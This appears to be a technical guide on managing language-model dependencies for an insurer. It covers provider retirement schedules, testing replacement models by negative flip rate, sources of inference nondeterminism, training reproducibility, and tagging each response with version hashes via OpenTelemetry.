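OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for image models and specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 customers got six months' notice, but on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027, although neither model's name marks it as a preview.

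In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Recent notice periods have been close to that minimum, with 61 days for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model. For its newest models, that date is about a year ahead, which makes it more useful for planning than the notice period.

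A reseller can have its own retirement dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model, for models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 7, 2026. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on the service before retirement. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's terms. The insurer therefore has to record both which model it buys and where it buys it.

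| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | What moves automatically | Minimum notice of retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Undated aliases of older models, and `chat-latest` | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks | Fail on the standard API |
| Anthropic | Full model names, dated or not | Short names of models before generation 4.6 | 60 days | Fail |
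| Google | Stable names, "usually" | Names ending in `latest` | 2 weeks for previews | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| AWS | Bedrock's own model names | Nothing at retirement | 6 months or 45 days for most new models | Fail without a private arrangement |

The last column matters most to the insurer. If requests fail, staff know within minutes that they need to act. If the provider forwards requests to a newer model, that model keeps labelling complaints, possibly differently. Forwarding is reasonable for a casual application whose owner prefers a changed answer to none, but an error that triggers a tested fallback is safer for the insurer.

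### Names that changed and models that disappeared

In May 2025, Google redirected a dated preview name to a newer model. It had released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on April 4. On May 6, 32 days later, it introduced `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and stated in its release notes that the older name would automatically point to the new model. Kilpatrick (2025), writing for Google in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced the change the same day and told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model".

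Some customers learned of the change from its effects. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer described requesting the March version and receiving a reply with the May version in its `modelVersion` field. The customer had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code. Techzine reported a developer's complaint that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were now running on a different model. A date in a model name leads customers to expect a fixed version, and they had no chance to test the May version before it replaced the March one. In Google's defence, the model was a preview and the company had announced the change publicly.

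Google has since rerouted stable names as well. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, 56 days after that model's general release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same day, it rerouted `gemini-3.5-flash` to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In July, Google's documentation had used `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name.

Governments can also remove a model. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. A promise of 60 days' notice did not protect their users. If the insurer had depended on one of them to sort 400 complaints each working day, about 5,200 would have been left unsorted by the time the model came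 back.

Planned retirements are less disruptive but much more common. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, August 5, 2025. On OpenAI's calendar, GPT-5 shuts down about 16 months after its snapshot date, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o after about 29 months. The insurer should therefore expect to replace its complaint sorter every year or two, even if it never wants a better one.

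Retirement dates can move in the meantime, so a customer who notes one and never checks it again may plan around the wrong date. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, another thread on Google's developer forum, a customer with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in production worried that Google would retire them on June 17, 2026, while the available successors were still previews. In September, Google stated that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice", but limited them to customers who had already used them. By November 5, the third-party tracker *Gemini 2.5 Pro* listed a December 1 shutdown date for that model.

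### Why providers don't keep every version

Even a model that few people use needs processors with its weights loaded, ready for the next request. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to its 2.5 models. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that its 2026 retirements would improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model.

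A provider may have safety reasons to change a running service as well as to retire it. If people find a way around a filter, the provider will want to update the filter for every model at once, without waiting for customers to switch to a new model name. The same applies to ordinary repairs, since a contract that froze the whole service would have left any customer who signed it with the image fault in GPT-6 Sol.

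Customers want stability because they have built around the old model's behavior. The insurer's staff chose the prompt's wording by trying it on one model, and the finance department counts the labels that this model produces. Each time the model is replaced, they have to repeat the tests, and perhaps a formal approval, for a system that was already working. Anthropic acknowledges drawbacks of this kind and adds that researchers can no longer make comparisons with retired models. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but customers cannot run a model while it is archived.

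These interests conflict more over the serving software than over the model's weights. A provider can keep a snapshot's weights unchanged for a year at a known cost, but it can't reasonably promise the same for the software, which may need security fixes. It can instead announce changes to the software with a date and a description, as OpenAI did for the image fault, so that customers know when to rerun their tests.

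### Choosing what to depend on

The cheapest choice is to keep the hosted model, use a snapshot name and maintain a retirement calendar. The insurer can replace the `name-only` entry in its lockfile with a fuller record:

```yaml
complaints:
  platform: OpenAI API
  model: gpt-5.1-2025-11-13
  client_library: {sha256: 6ad2}
  prompt: {sha256: 0c95}
  settings: {sha256: b117}
  shutdown: 2027-04-01
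  replacement_test_starts: 2026-12-07
  fallback: {base: 91ab, prompt: 44e0, last_tested: 2026-11-30}
```

OpenAI's API returns a model list with an optional `shutdown_date` field, so a script can check the field every day and alert staff when a date appears or changes. The same script can compare the model named in each reply with the one requested. That check would have exposed the Gemini redirect on the first day, but it only works if the provider reports the name truthfully.

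The prompt and test questions belong in the insurer's own repository. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its Evals testing platform for shutdown on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the prompts into their application code. Fine-tuned models are harder to move. OpenAI shuts them down together with their base model, so customers can keep their training examples but have to fine-tune another model.

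When an organization runs an open-weight model in-house, no provider can retire it. The insurer already does this for its main assistant, so it could use the same checkpoint with a second prompt to sort complaints. It would then control every change, but would also have to buy enough hardware for the busiest hour and install its own security fixes. It can use the test set to check whether the open model sorts complaints well enough.

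A third-party host can run an open-weight model, but it can also stop offering it. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of OpenAI's two open-weight models, after which requests naming them would fail. A customer can download the same weights and move to another host, which is impossible with a closed model. The new host may run the weights at a different precision or on a different engine, so the customer still needs to test the move, though less extensively than a change of model.

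Any of these arrangements can have a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable. The fallback should come from a different provider or run in-house, since an outage or government order that stops one model may also stop the provider's other models. It also needs its own prompt, because wording tuned to one model may work badly on another. Finally, it needs regular use, because once AWS has announced a model's retirement, customers who go 15 days without using it may lose access, and an unused fallback could be unavailable when it is needed. Sending it a few dozen test complaints every week keeps the account active and gives staff a recent score.

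Large customers can negotiate. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a model's public shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between customers and model providers. A useful contract would name the snapshot and the numerical precision, set a notice period, and require dated notices of changes to routers and filters. It would also guarantee a period when the old and new models both run, so that the customer can compare them. A contract cannot override an export control, so the insurer would still need the fallback.

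### Testing a replacement

OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a replacement before the old model is retired. OpenAI suggests sending representative requests to both models and comparing their outputs, response times and cost. An average score is not enough, because a new model can do better overall but fail at tasks its predecessor did well.

The negative flip rate measures these losses. It is the share of test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

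negative flip rate = (items that go from right to wrong) / (all test items)

Suppose the insurer's staff label 1,000 past complaints and run both models on them. The old model gets 840 right and the new one 870, but the new model mislabels 50 complaints that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 790 | 50 | 840 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 80 | 160 |
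| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. The new model also corrects 80 of the old model's errors, for a net gain of 30. The totals of 840 and 870 alone do not determine the number of negative flips. It could be anywhere from 0, if the new model is still right on every item the old model got right, to 130, if all the new model's errors fall on those items.

Whether 50 flips are acceptable depends on which complaints they affect. Suppose 30 are urgent complaints that the new model marks as routine, while 5 of the 80 corrections concern urgent ones. If a mistake on an urgent complaint costs the insurer ten times as much as any other, the flips cost 30 × 10 + 20 = 320 units and the corrections save 5 × 10 + 75 = 125, so the new model would be the worse choice even though it is more accurate. Staff can guard against this by setting a separate limit on flips among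 urgent complaints before they see the results.

The test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. Exactly one of the two models is right on 130 complaints. If the models were equally good, the new one would be right on about 65 of these, with a standard deviation of ½√130, or 5.7. It is right on 80, which is 2.6 standard deviations above 65 and unlikely to be luck. In a test of 100 complaints with the same proportions, it would be right on 8 of 13, which could easily happen by chance. Such a test might also contain only three urgent flips, too few to show a pattern.

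Some flips may come from randomness rather than the change of model, because a hosted model can label the same complaint differently from one run to the next. Staff can estimate how many by running the old model twice on the same complaints. If 15 answers go from right to wrong between those runs, a similar number of the 50 flips may be random. Running each complaint several times on both models and comparing the majority labels removes much of this randomness.

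Customers' reports after the Gemini changes fit this pattern, though they are anecdotes without counts. One participant in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* accepted that the June 2025 version had far better benchmark results, but found it worse than the May version at summarising legal texts, where it left out facts that create liability. Kilpatrick's leading evidence that the May version was improved was a ranking for building web apps. An insurer can't use a provider's benchmark to work out how many of its own complaints will get a different result after a model change.

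The old prompt may be part of the problem. Staff should first run the new model with the prompt unchanged to see what would happen if the provider redirected the name to it. They can then study the flips and revise the wording. They should run the final test on fresh complaints, since a prompt adjusted to fix 50 known failures will look better on those 50 than on new complaints. The revised prompt gets its own hash and lockfile entry, tied to the new model.

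The test should also cover the program that reads the model's output. In September 2026, Google replaced a preview agent with a version that renamed its file tools and changed the format of their inputs. Customers who read only the agent's final text had to change only the agent's name. Those whose programs handled its tool calls had 18 days to rewrite their code before Google shut down the old version. In the insurer's case, a new model might write its labels in a different format, which could make the finance department's count wrong.

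Past complaints may not resemble future ones, so the last step is a shadow run. The system sends a copy of each live complaint to the new model but acts only on the old model's label. Staff then review only the complaints that the two models label differently, because there can be no flip where the labels match. In the worked example, they would check between 130 and 210 complaints instead of 1,000. The shadow run and any repeat runs need the old model, so the test in the insurer's calendar starts almost four months before the shutdown date. Staff should also save the old model's answers to the whole test set, because they may be unable to reproduce them after April 1, 2027.

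## Getting the same output from the same versions

A hosted model may give the insurer different answers to the same question, even while the model is still available. The assistant the insurer runs in-house can vary in the same way. If the staff restore every part in the lockfile, confirm every hash and ask about the burst pipe again, the reply may be worded differently and occasionally mean something different.

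The staff should first check that the model received the same input. The input can change because a tool that looks up a claim returns its current status, and some prompt templates insert the date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone made outputs on different GPUs diverge for up to 37.6% of prompts, even though a hash of the template would have stayed the same.

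Even when the versions and inputs match, outputs can differ for two reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intentional nondeterminism, which comes from choosing words at random, from unintentional nondeterminism, which comes from small numerical differences in the model's calculations.

### Random sampling and seeds

A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score *z* for every possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

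P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures, the software uses a pseudo-random number to pick each token. Reusing a seed reproduces the same sequence of numbers, but it doesn't prevent rounding differences in the token probabilities, which can change the choice. For example, if the number is 0.7305, the software picks the first token when its probability is 0.731, but picks the second when rounding lowers that probability to 0.730.

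### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. The format stores about 16 significant digits, and near 10²⁰ the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so −10²⁰ + 1 in the second sum rounds back to −10²⁰ and the 1 is lost.

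Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely than 32-bit ones. In one of these, BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

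Such a difference affects the text only when two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The model generates each token from the text so far, so every later token depends on the changed word.

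Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how soon replies to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated them on a server handling several requests at once. The two replies to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### How other requests change the answer

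In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He argued that a common explanation for differing outputs misses the main cause. The explanation, a version of which he quoted from Yuan and colleagues, is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

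He traced most of the variation to batch size. A server processes several requests together to use a GPU efficiently, and the size of this batch changes as requests arrive and finish. Kernels, the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide up a sum differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone in the batch, two processors share it and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. A policyholder's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the assistant, even though the model never mixes their text with hers.

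To see the effect on whole replies, He asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 different replies must therefore have diverged later, at other near-ties.

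Horace He fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

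The insurer's adapter may be an exception to He's claim that a model's ordinary calculations contain no "atomic adds", the operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. *Batch Invariance*, documentation for the widely used open-source inference engine vLLM, describes replacing atomic adds in the code for LoRA adapters when the batch-invariant mode is on. In the normal mode, timing could therefore change the assistant's replies even when the batch size stays the same.

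Most of these differences don't change a decision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examines whether batching affects a model's refusals. A review of 63 apparent changes found that 17 were real, or about 0.16% of the full set after correction. In a test of 55 cases chosen as likely to change, 22 labels flipped on standard vLLM and none flipped with batch invariance turned on.

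### Deterministic inference in 2026

An operator can now turn on batch invariance with one setting in either vLLM or SGLang, another open-source engine. vLLM's developers still label the feature as beta. They have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight models, and it works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. SGLang also lets each request have its own seed, which makes sampling at higher temperatures repeatable.

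Operators should still test their own set-up. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that required two runs to match and failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, even with batch invariance on. A simple check is to send each question alone, then in small and large batches, and count the distinct replies to it.

The slowdown varies widely with the model and workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% on an 8-billion-parameter model and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues found that batch invariance increased the time for a single step of text generation for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. A single request that needs deterministic output can also slow down the others in its batch. When Gond and colleagues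 added an eleventh request to a batch on SGLang, total output was 931 tokens a second in normal mode, but 415 if that request needed deterministic output.

Both groups have built faster methods. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but always generates text in batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy requests. It also processes each new prompt by itself. This works because most fast kernels treat all positions alike when the batch size is fixed. With CoRun, the same step took 32.6 milliseconds. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in groups of fixed size and replaces any that differ before the user sees them. It recalculates tokens only for requests that need exact repetition, so an insurer could use it just for replies about coverage.

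These guarantees apply only to a fixed set-up. CoRun's guarantee requires the same weights, sampling settings, software, hardware and division of the model among GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through a standard method on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and none gave identical bits on all three, even in 32-bit arithmetic. All seven matched when they used their own kernels, ReproFuse, which use the same order of addition on every GPU. ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, which do most of the calculation, so it does not guarantee identical replies from the whole model.

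The insurer's lockfile therefore needs an entry for how the model runs:

```yaml
serving:
  container: {digest: c6f2}
  gpu: {type: H100, count: 1, driver: 580.95}
  batch_invariant: true
  sampling: {temperature: 0, seed: 42}
```

### What hosted models guarantee

A customer of a hosted model cannot turn on batch invariance and has to rely on the settings the provider offers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed and a `system_fingerprint`, an identifier for the weights, infrastructure and configuration behind a reply. OpenAI promised only its "best effort" at consistency. A customer can use a new fingerprint to detect a change on the provider's side, but a matching fingerprint does not guarantee the same reply. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests with the same seed, a temperature of 0 and the same fingerprint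 produced four different texts.

OpenAI has since archived that guide. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in its Chat Completions interface and left it out of the newer Responses interface. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects.

Other providers are similarly cautious:

| Provider | What it offers |
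|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | A seed and fingerprint, but replies can vary when both match |
| Google, according to LangChain | A best-effort seed |
| Cohere | The same tokens from consecutive requests with one seed, until a model update |
| Anthropic | A temperature setting on some models, not fully deterministic even at 0 |

Anthropic has removed even the temperature setting from some models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The insurer should therefore plan for some variation in the complaint sorter's replies and keep those it may need later.

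### Whether a training run can be repeated

Cesarano and Monperrus write that trained artifacts "cannot be reproduced bit-for-bit". Training has more sources of variation than inference. The software sets the starting values of new weights at random and shuffles the examples. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the model also samples the answers it learns from. Fixing the seeds can repeat these random choices, but it doesn't control variation in the arithmetic. Horace He notes that a common method for calculating updates to the attention layers uses atomic adds, whose order can change between runs, and that one version without them needs 40% more computation. When several GPUs share the work, the order in which they combine their results can also affect the output.

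None of this makes training irreproducible in principle. In its simplest form, each training step calculates

*wₜ₊₁* = *wₜ* − *η* *g*(*wₜ*, *bₜ*)

where *wₜ* is the current weights, *bₜ* the next batch of examples, *g* the direction of the correction and *η* its size. If two runs start from the same weights, use the same batches and do the same arithmetic in the same order, they have the same weights after the first step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. A single different bit breaks the match, and later steps can enlarge the difference.

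LMSYS used slime, a reinforcement-learning framework, to produce identical training curves in two separate runs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The team made the sampled answers deterministic, switched to an older attention kernel, used a fixed method of communication between GPUs and turned on the training software's deterministic modes. Identical curves are good evidence that the runs matched, although matching hashes of the final checkpoints would be more direct. slime's *Reproducibility* provides a script for repeating a run on a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

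Such settings can slow a model down and increase its memory use. The settings in AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* turn off many fused operations, which combine several calculations for speed. They also use a form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the memory needed for those scores. If a developer adds a new fused operation, one of the project's tests fails until someone has checked the operation and added it to a list.

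Matching arithmetic can also make training more stable. In one of He's experiments, small numerical differences between the software that sampled answers and the software that trained the model on them made the reward collapse partway through training. When both produced identical numbers, training went smoothly. A mathematical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

Runs on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer show that trained artifacts can sometimes be reproduced exactly, but not that a developer could repeat months of training on thousands of GPUs, where a hardware failure can change how the work is divided. Developers rarely hold constant everything that exact reproduction requires, and outsiders seldom have the data, code and hardware to try, so retraining is rarely a practical way to verify how a developer made a model. The insurer should keep its finished adapter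 file, because the training recipe alone may not produce the same file again.

### Three standards of reproducibility

How much repeatability to pay for depends on which standard the insurer needs:

- **Same bytes:** the same input and seed always produce exactly the same output.
- **Same distribution of outputs:** every possible reply to a prompt has the same probability in both systems. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write this as P_A(*y*|*x*) = P_B(*y*|*x*) for the prompts *x* that users send. Any two individual replies may still differ.
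- **Same score on a test suite:** the two systems' average results on fixed questions agree within a chosen margin.

Two systems that produce the same bytes for every input and seed also have the same output distribution and expected score. The reverse is not true, since two models with equal scores can still differ by many negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

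| Purpose | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a disputed reply | Same bytes | A similar reply may make a different promise |
| Debugging the inference engine | Same bytes | Any difference then points to a fault |
| Checking that a new host runs the same model | Same distribution | Individual replies vary even on an honest service |
| Comparing models in research | Same score, within error bars | The claim concerns average performance |
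| Approving a replacement model | Same or better score, with a limit on new errors | The new model is supposed to differ |

Comparing distributions requires a statistical test that allows for ordinary noise. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

A test score can be unstable too, even with greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points (nearly three questions) on AIME'24, a 30-question mathematics test, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 questions. They recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

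To replay a disputed reply exactly, the insurer must have had the deterministic mode on when the customer first asked her question. If it uses the faster mode in production and the deterministic one only for investigations, reruns will match each other but may not match the reply she received. A saved copy of the reply is enough to show what the assistant told her. An exact rerun can also show that the recorded assembly produces that reply, provided the insurer has saved the passages and tool results the model read.

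## Recording which versions produced each response

The lockfile lists the versions the insurer's staff meant to deploy, but it can't show which versions handled a particular customer's question. One server may still be running last week's adapter after the others have restarted, and an experiment may give some customers a different prompt. To explain a disputed reply about burst pipes, the staff need a record the system made while answering.

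### Why ordinary dashboards miss a fall in quality

Operations teams usually monitor how many requests fail and how long requests take, often using p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Neither measure changes when a mismatched index makes the assistant answer questions about burst pipes with passages about windscreens, because the search takes as long as before and the server still reports success.

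A fault can even make the charts look better. If a new filter wrongly rejects questions before they reach the model, the average response time falls, because a stock refusal takes less time to send than a full reply.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with the identifiers of the checkpoint, prompt template, index snapshot, guardrail configuration and decoding settings (such as temperature and seed) that produced it. The identifiers must be precise enough to distinguish a changed document collection from an unchanged one, and a program must be able to compare them, so a hash is suitable.

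The insurer's record must also identify the adapter, the embedding model, the build of the serving software and the customer's experiment group. It must include the passages and tool results in the model's input, because these differ between requests.

### One request, step by step

A trace is the log of every step taken to answer one request. Each step produces a span, an entry with a start time, a duration and a set of named fields. All the spans in a trace share an ID, and each also records the ID of the step that started it, so a tracing tool can put them back in order.

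Suppose the policyholder asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe and whether the insurer has paid last week's claim. Her trace could look like this, with the hashes again cut to four digits:

```
invoke_workflow policy-assistant  2,140 ms  assembly 41, container c6f2, group B
├─ embeddings                        18 ms  embedder a3d9
├─ retrieval policy-documents        35 ms  index 77c4; burst-pipes 0.91, leaks 0.84
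├─ chat                             620 ms  base 91ab, adapter 2f70, prompt 5d12, temp 0
├─ execute_tool claim_status         90 ms  definition 19e7; result "under review"
├─ chat                           1,360 ms  base 91ab, adapter 2f70, prompt 5d12, temp 0
└─ guardrail                         12 ms  rules 3b66; passed
```

The first span covers the whole request, so it holds the details that apply to every step. The next two record which embedding model encoded the question, which index the system searched, and which passages it retrieved, with their scores. Without the two hashes, staff could see that a windscreen passage ranked first but not that the index and the embedding model were mismatched.

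In the first `chat` span, the model requests the claim's status instead of replying. The tool's span must include the result, because the claims database may return a different one tomorrow. The second `chat` span repeats the model's versions because a router could have sent that call to another server. The last span records the guardrail's rules and its decision. If the guardrail had rewritten the reply, the staff would need both the draft and the final text to tell whether the model or the guardrail had introduced an error.

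The program that loads each file should supply that file's hash. For example, an inference engine can hash the weights once at start-up and add the result to every span it produces. If servers copied hashes from the lockfile instead, a server still running last week's adapter would report the new adapter's hash.

The trace also depends on every part passing the ID along. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway, a server that relays calls to models, records only the traffic that goes through it. The insurer's gateway might record both `chat` steps but not the search between the question and the reply.

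### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and measurements, so that programs from different suppliers can contribute to the same trace. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to fields, most of which begin with `gen_ai`. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists them, and they cover the insurer's record unevenly:

| Part of the record | Standard AI field | What the field leaves out |
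|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Model requested and model that responded | A hash of the weights, and their precision |
| Adapter | None of its own | The adapter's version |
| Prompt | Prompt name, and optionally the full instructions | A version number or hash |
| Index | Data source ID | The snapshot |
| Passages | Optional list of document IDs and scores | The version of each document |
| Guardrail | None | The rules and the decision |
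| Decoding settings | Temperature, seed, token limit and others | Whether batch-invariant mode was on |
| Tools | Name, arguments and result, and optionally the definition | The version of the code behind the tool |
| Whole assistant | Agent version | The versions of its parts |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends giving a fine-tuned model a more specific name than its base model. The insurer could therefore put the adapter's hash in the model name, and it could also use the lockfile's hash as the agent version. OpenTelemetry's general conventions include a `service.version` field for the software build and fields for feature flags, which can hold the experiment group.

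In an April 2026 copy of its conventions for model calls, OpenTelemetry labels all the AI fields "Development", and only the error type and the server's address and port are stable. Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for stabilising the AI fields, but considered it reasonable to build on them because the core concepts had settled. In June, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by August 21, according to Wang. New fields may appear there first.

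Monitoring can fail silently when field names change. OpenTelemetry, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but libraries that already used the older conventions are supposed to keep sending the old names until an operator switches them over. Until then, a chart that queries the new name will show nothing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) warns that such mismatches produce zeros on dashboards with no error message. The insurer can guard against this by pinning its tracing library in the package lockfile and using OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool to check the fields the library actually sends.

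### Whether serving systems lack these records

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that mainstream serving stacks had no artifact-aware instrumentation, their term for tagging each response with the versions that produced it. Of the five items they want in each tag, only the decoding settings have a full set of standard fields. The checkpoint, prompt and index have fields for a name or ID but not for an exact version, and the guardrail has no field. The monitoring company Sentry classes guardrail steps as "other" in its own field, which its *Gen_ai Attributes* marks as not part of OpenTelemetry.

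Their claim therefore fairly describes what operators get by default, but it overstates how hard the gap is to close. OpenTelemetry lets anyone add custom fields, so the insurer could start sending `insurer.index.sha256` as soon as an engineer had written the code. There is still no agreed field name that the makers of indexes, guardrails and inference engines would all fill in without being asked. Even the existing names take work to adopt. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the substantial engineering time needed to add tracing to each new framework, and a test of whether AI agents can do much of that work.

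### Tracing tools

Tracing tools store spans and let staff search them. Langfuse and MLflow can both keep numbered versions of a prompt and link a model call to the version it used. MLflow can also link traces to a version of the whole application. Arize AI's Phoenix uses the OpenInference trace format, which has a field for the prompt template's version. With any of the three, the insurer would still need custom fields for its index snapshot and guardrail rules.

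It should also check that the tool keeps the fields it receives. In a May 2026 review, Groves, whose employer Datadog sells a competing product, reported that adapters for Langfuse and OpenInference removed the standard `gen_ai` fields and rewrote the data under their own names. A customer who later moved to another tool might have to translate old traces before comparing them with new ones. For OpenInference, however, Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an option that writes both sets of names, along with tests that check the output using Weaver.

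Data types can also cause problems. Groves found that Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, used the right names but sent every value as text, so a tool had to convert "42" to a number before adding up token counts. Before choosing a tool, a team can test it by sending one request with known hashes and checking that a search for each hash finds that request.

### What the records cost to store

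A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so adding one to each of 10 million requests a day takes 320 MB. Seven hashes, for the base checkpoint, adapter, embedding model, index, prompt, guardrail and container, take seven times as much:

7 × 32 bytes × 10,000,000 = 2.24 GB a day

That is about 818 GB a year before compression, and the hashes compress well because the same few repeat millions of times. Writing the hashes as hexadecimal text doubles the uncompressed figure. The conversations take far more space. If the questions, passages and replies average 8 KB a request, they take up 80 GB a day, and the seven hashes add less than 3% to that.

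Storing one hash of the whole lockfile with each request takes less space, 320 MB a day, plus one copy of each lockfile for looking up the parts. This works if every request uses exactly the versions in the lockfile. But suppose the insurer tries a new prompt on 10% of customers while every request carries the hash of assembly 41. If the new prompt produces worse replies, nobody can use the hash to tell them apart from the rest. The same problem occurs when a router sends some requests to a quantized copy of the model, or when some servers load the nightly index an hour before others.

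The insurer could instead hash the combination of versions that handled each request, and save a list of the parts in each combination. Two prompts, two checkpoints and three sets of guardrail rules make only 12 combinations, so the lists take almost no space. But the system can't compute the hash until the request is finished, because a fallback model might take over halfway through. Staff also have to look up which combinations contain a part before they can search for it. Separate hashes avoid both problems and take up an extra 1.92 GB a day, which is reasonable for most services of this size.

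### Conversations that operators can't keep

The seven hashes contain nothing the customer wrote, but a full trace may include her name, her address and the details of her claim. OpenTelemetry makes the fields for prompts and replies optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. An operator can also remove sensitive text before storing a trace. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers how to do this in the Collector, a program that receives traces and forwards them to storage.

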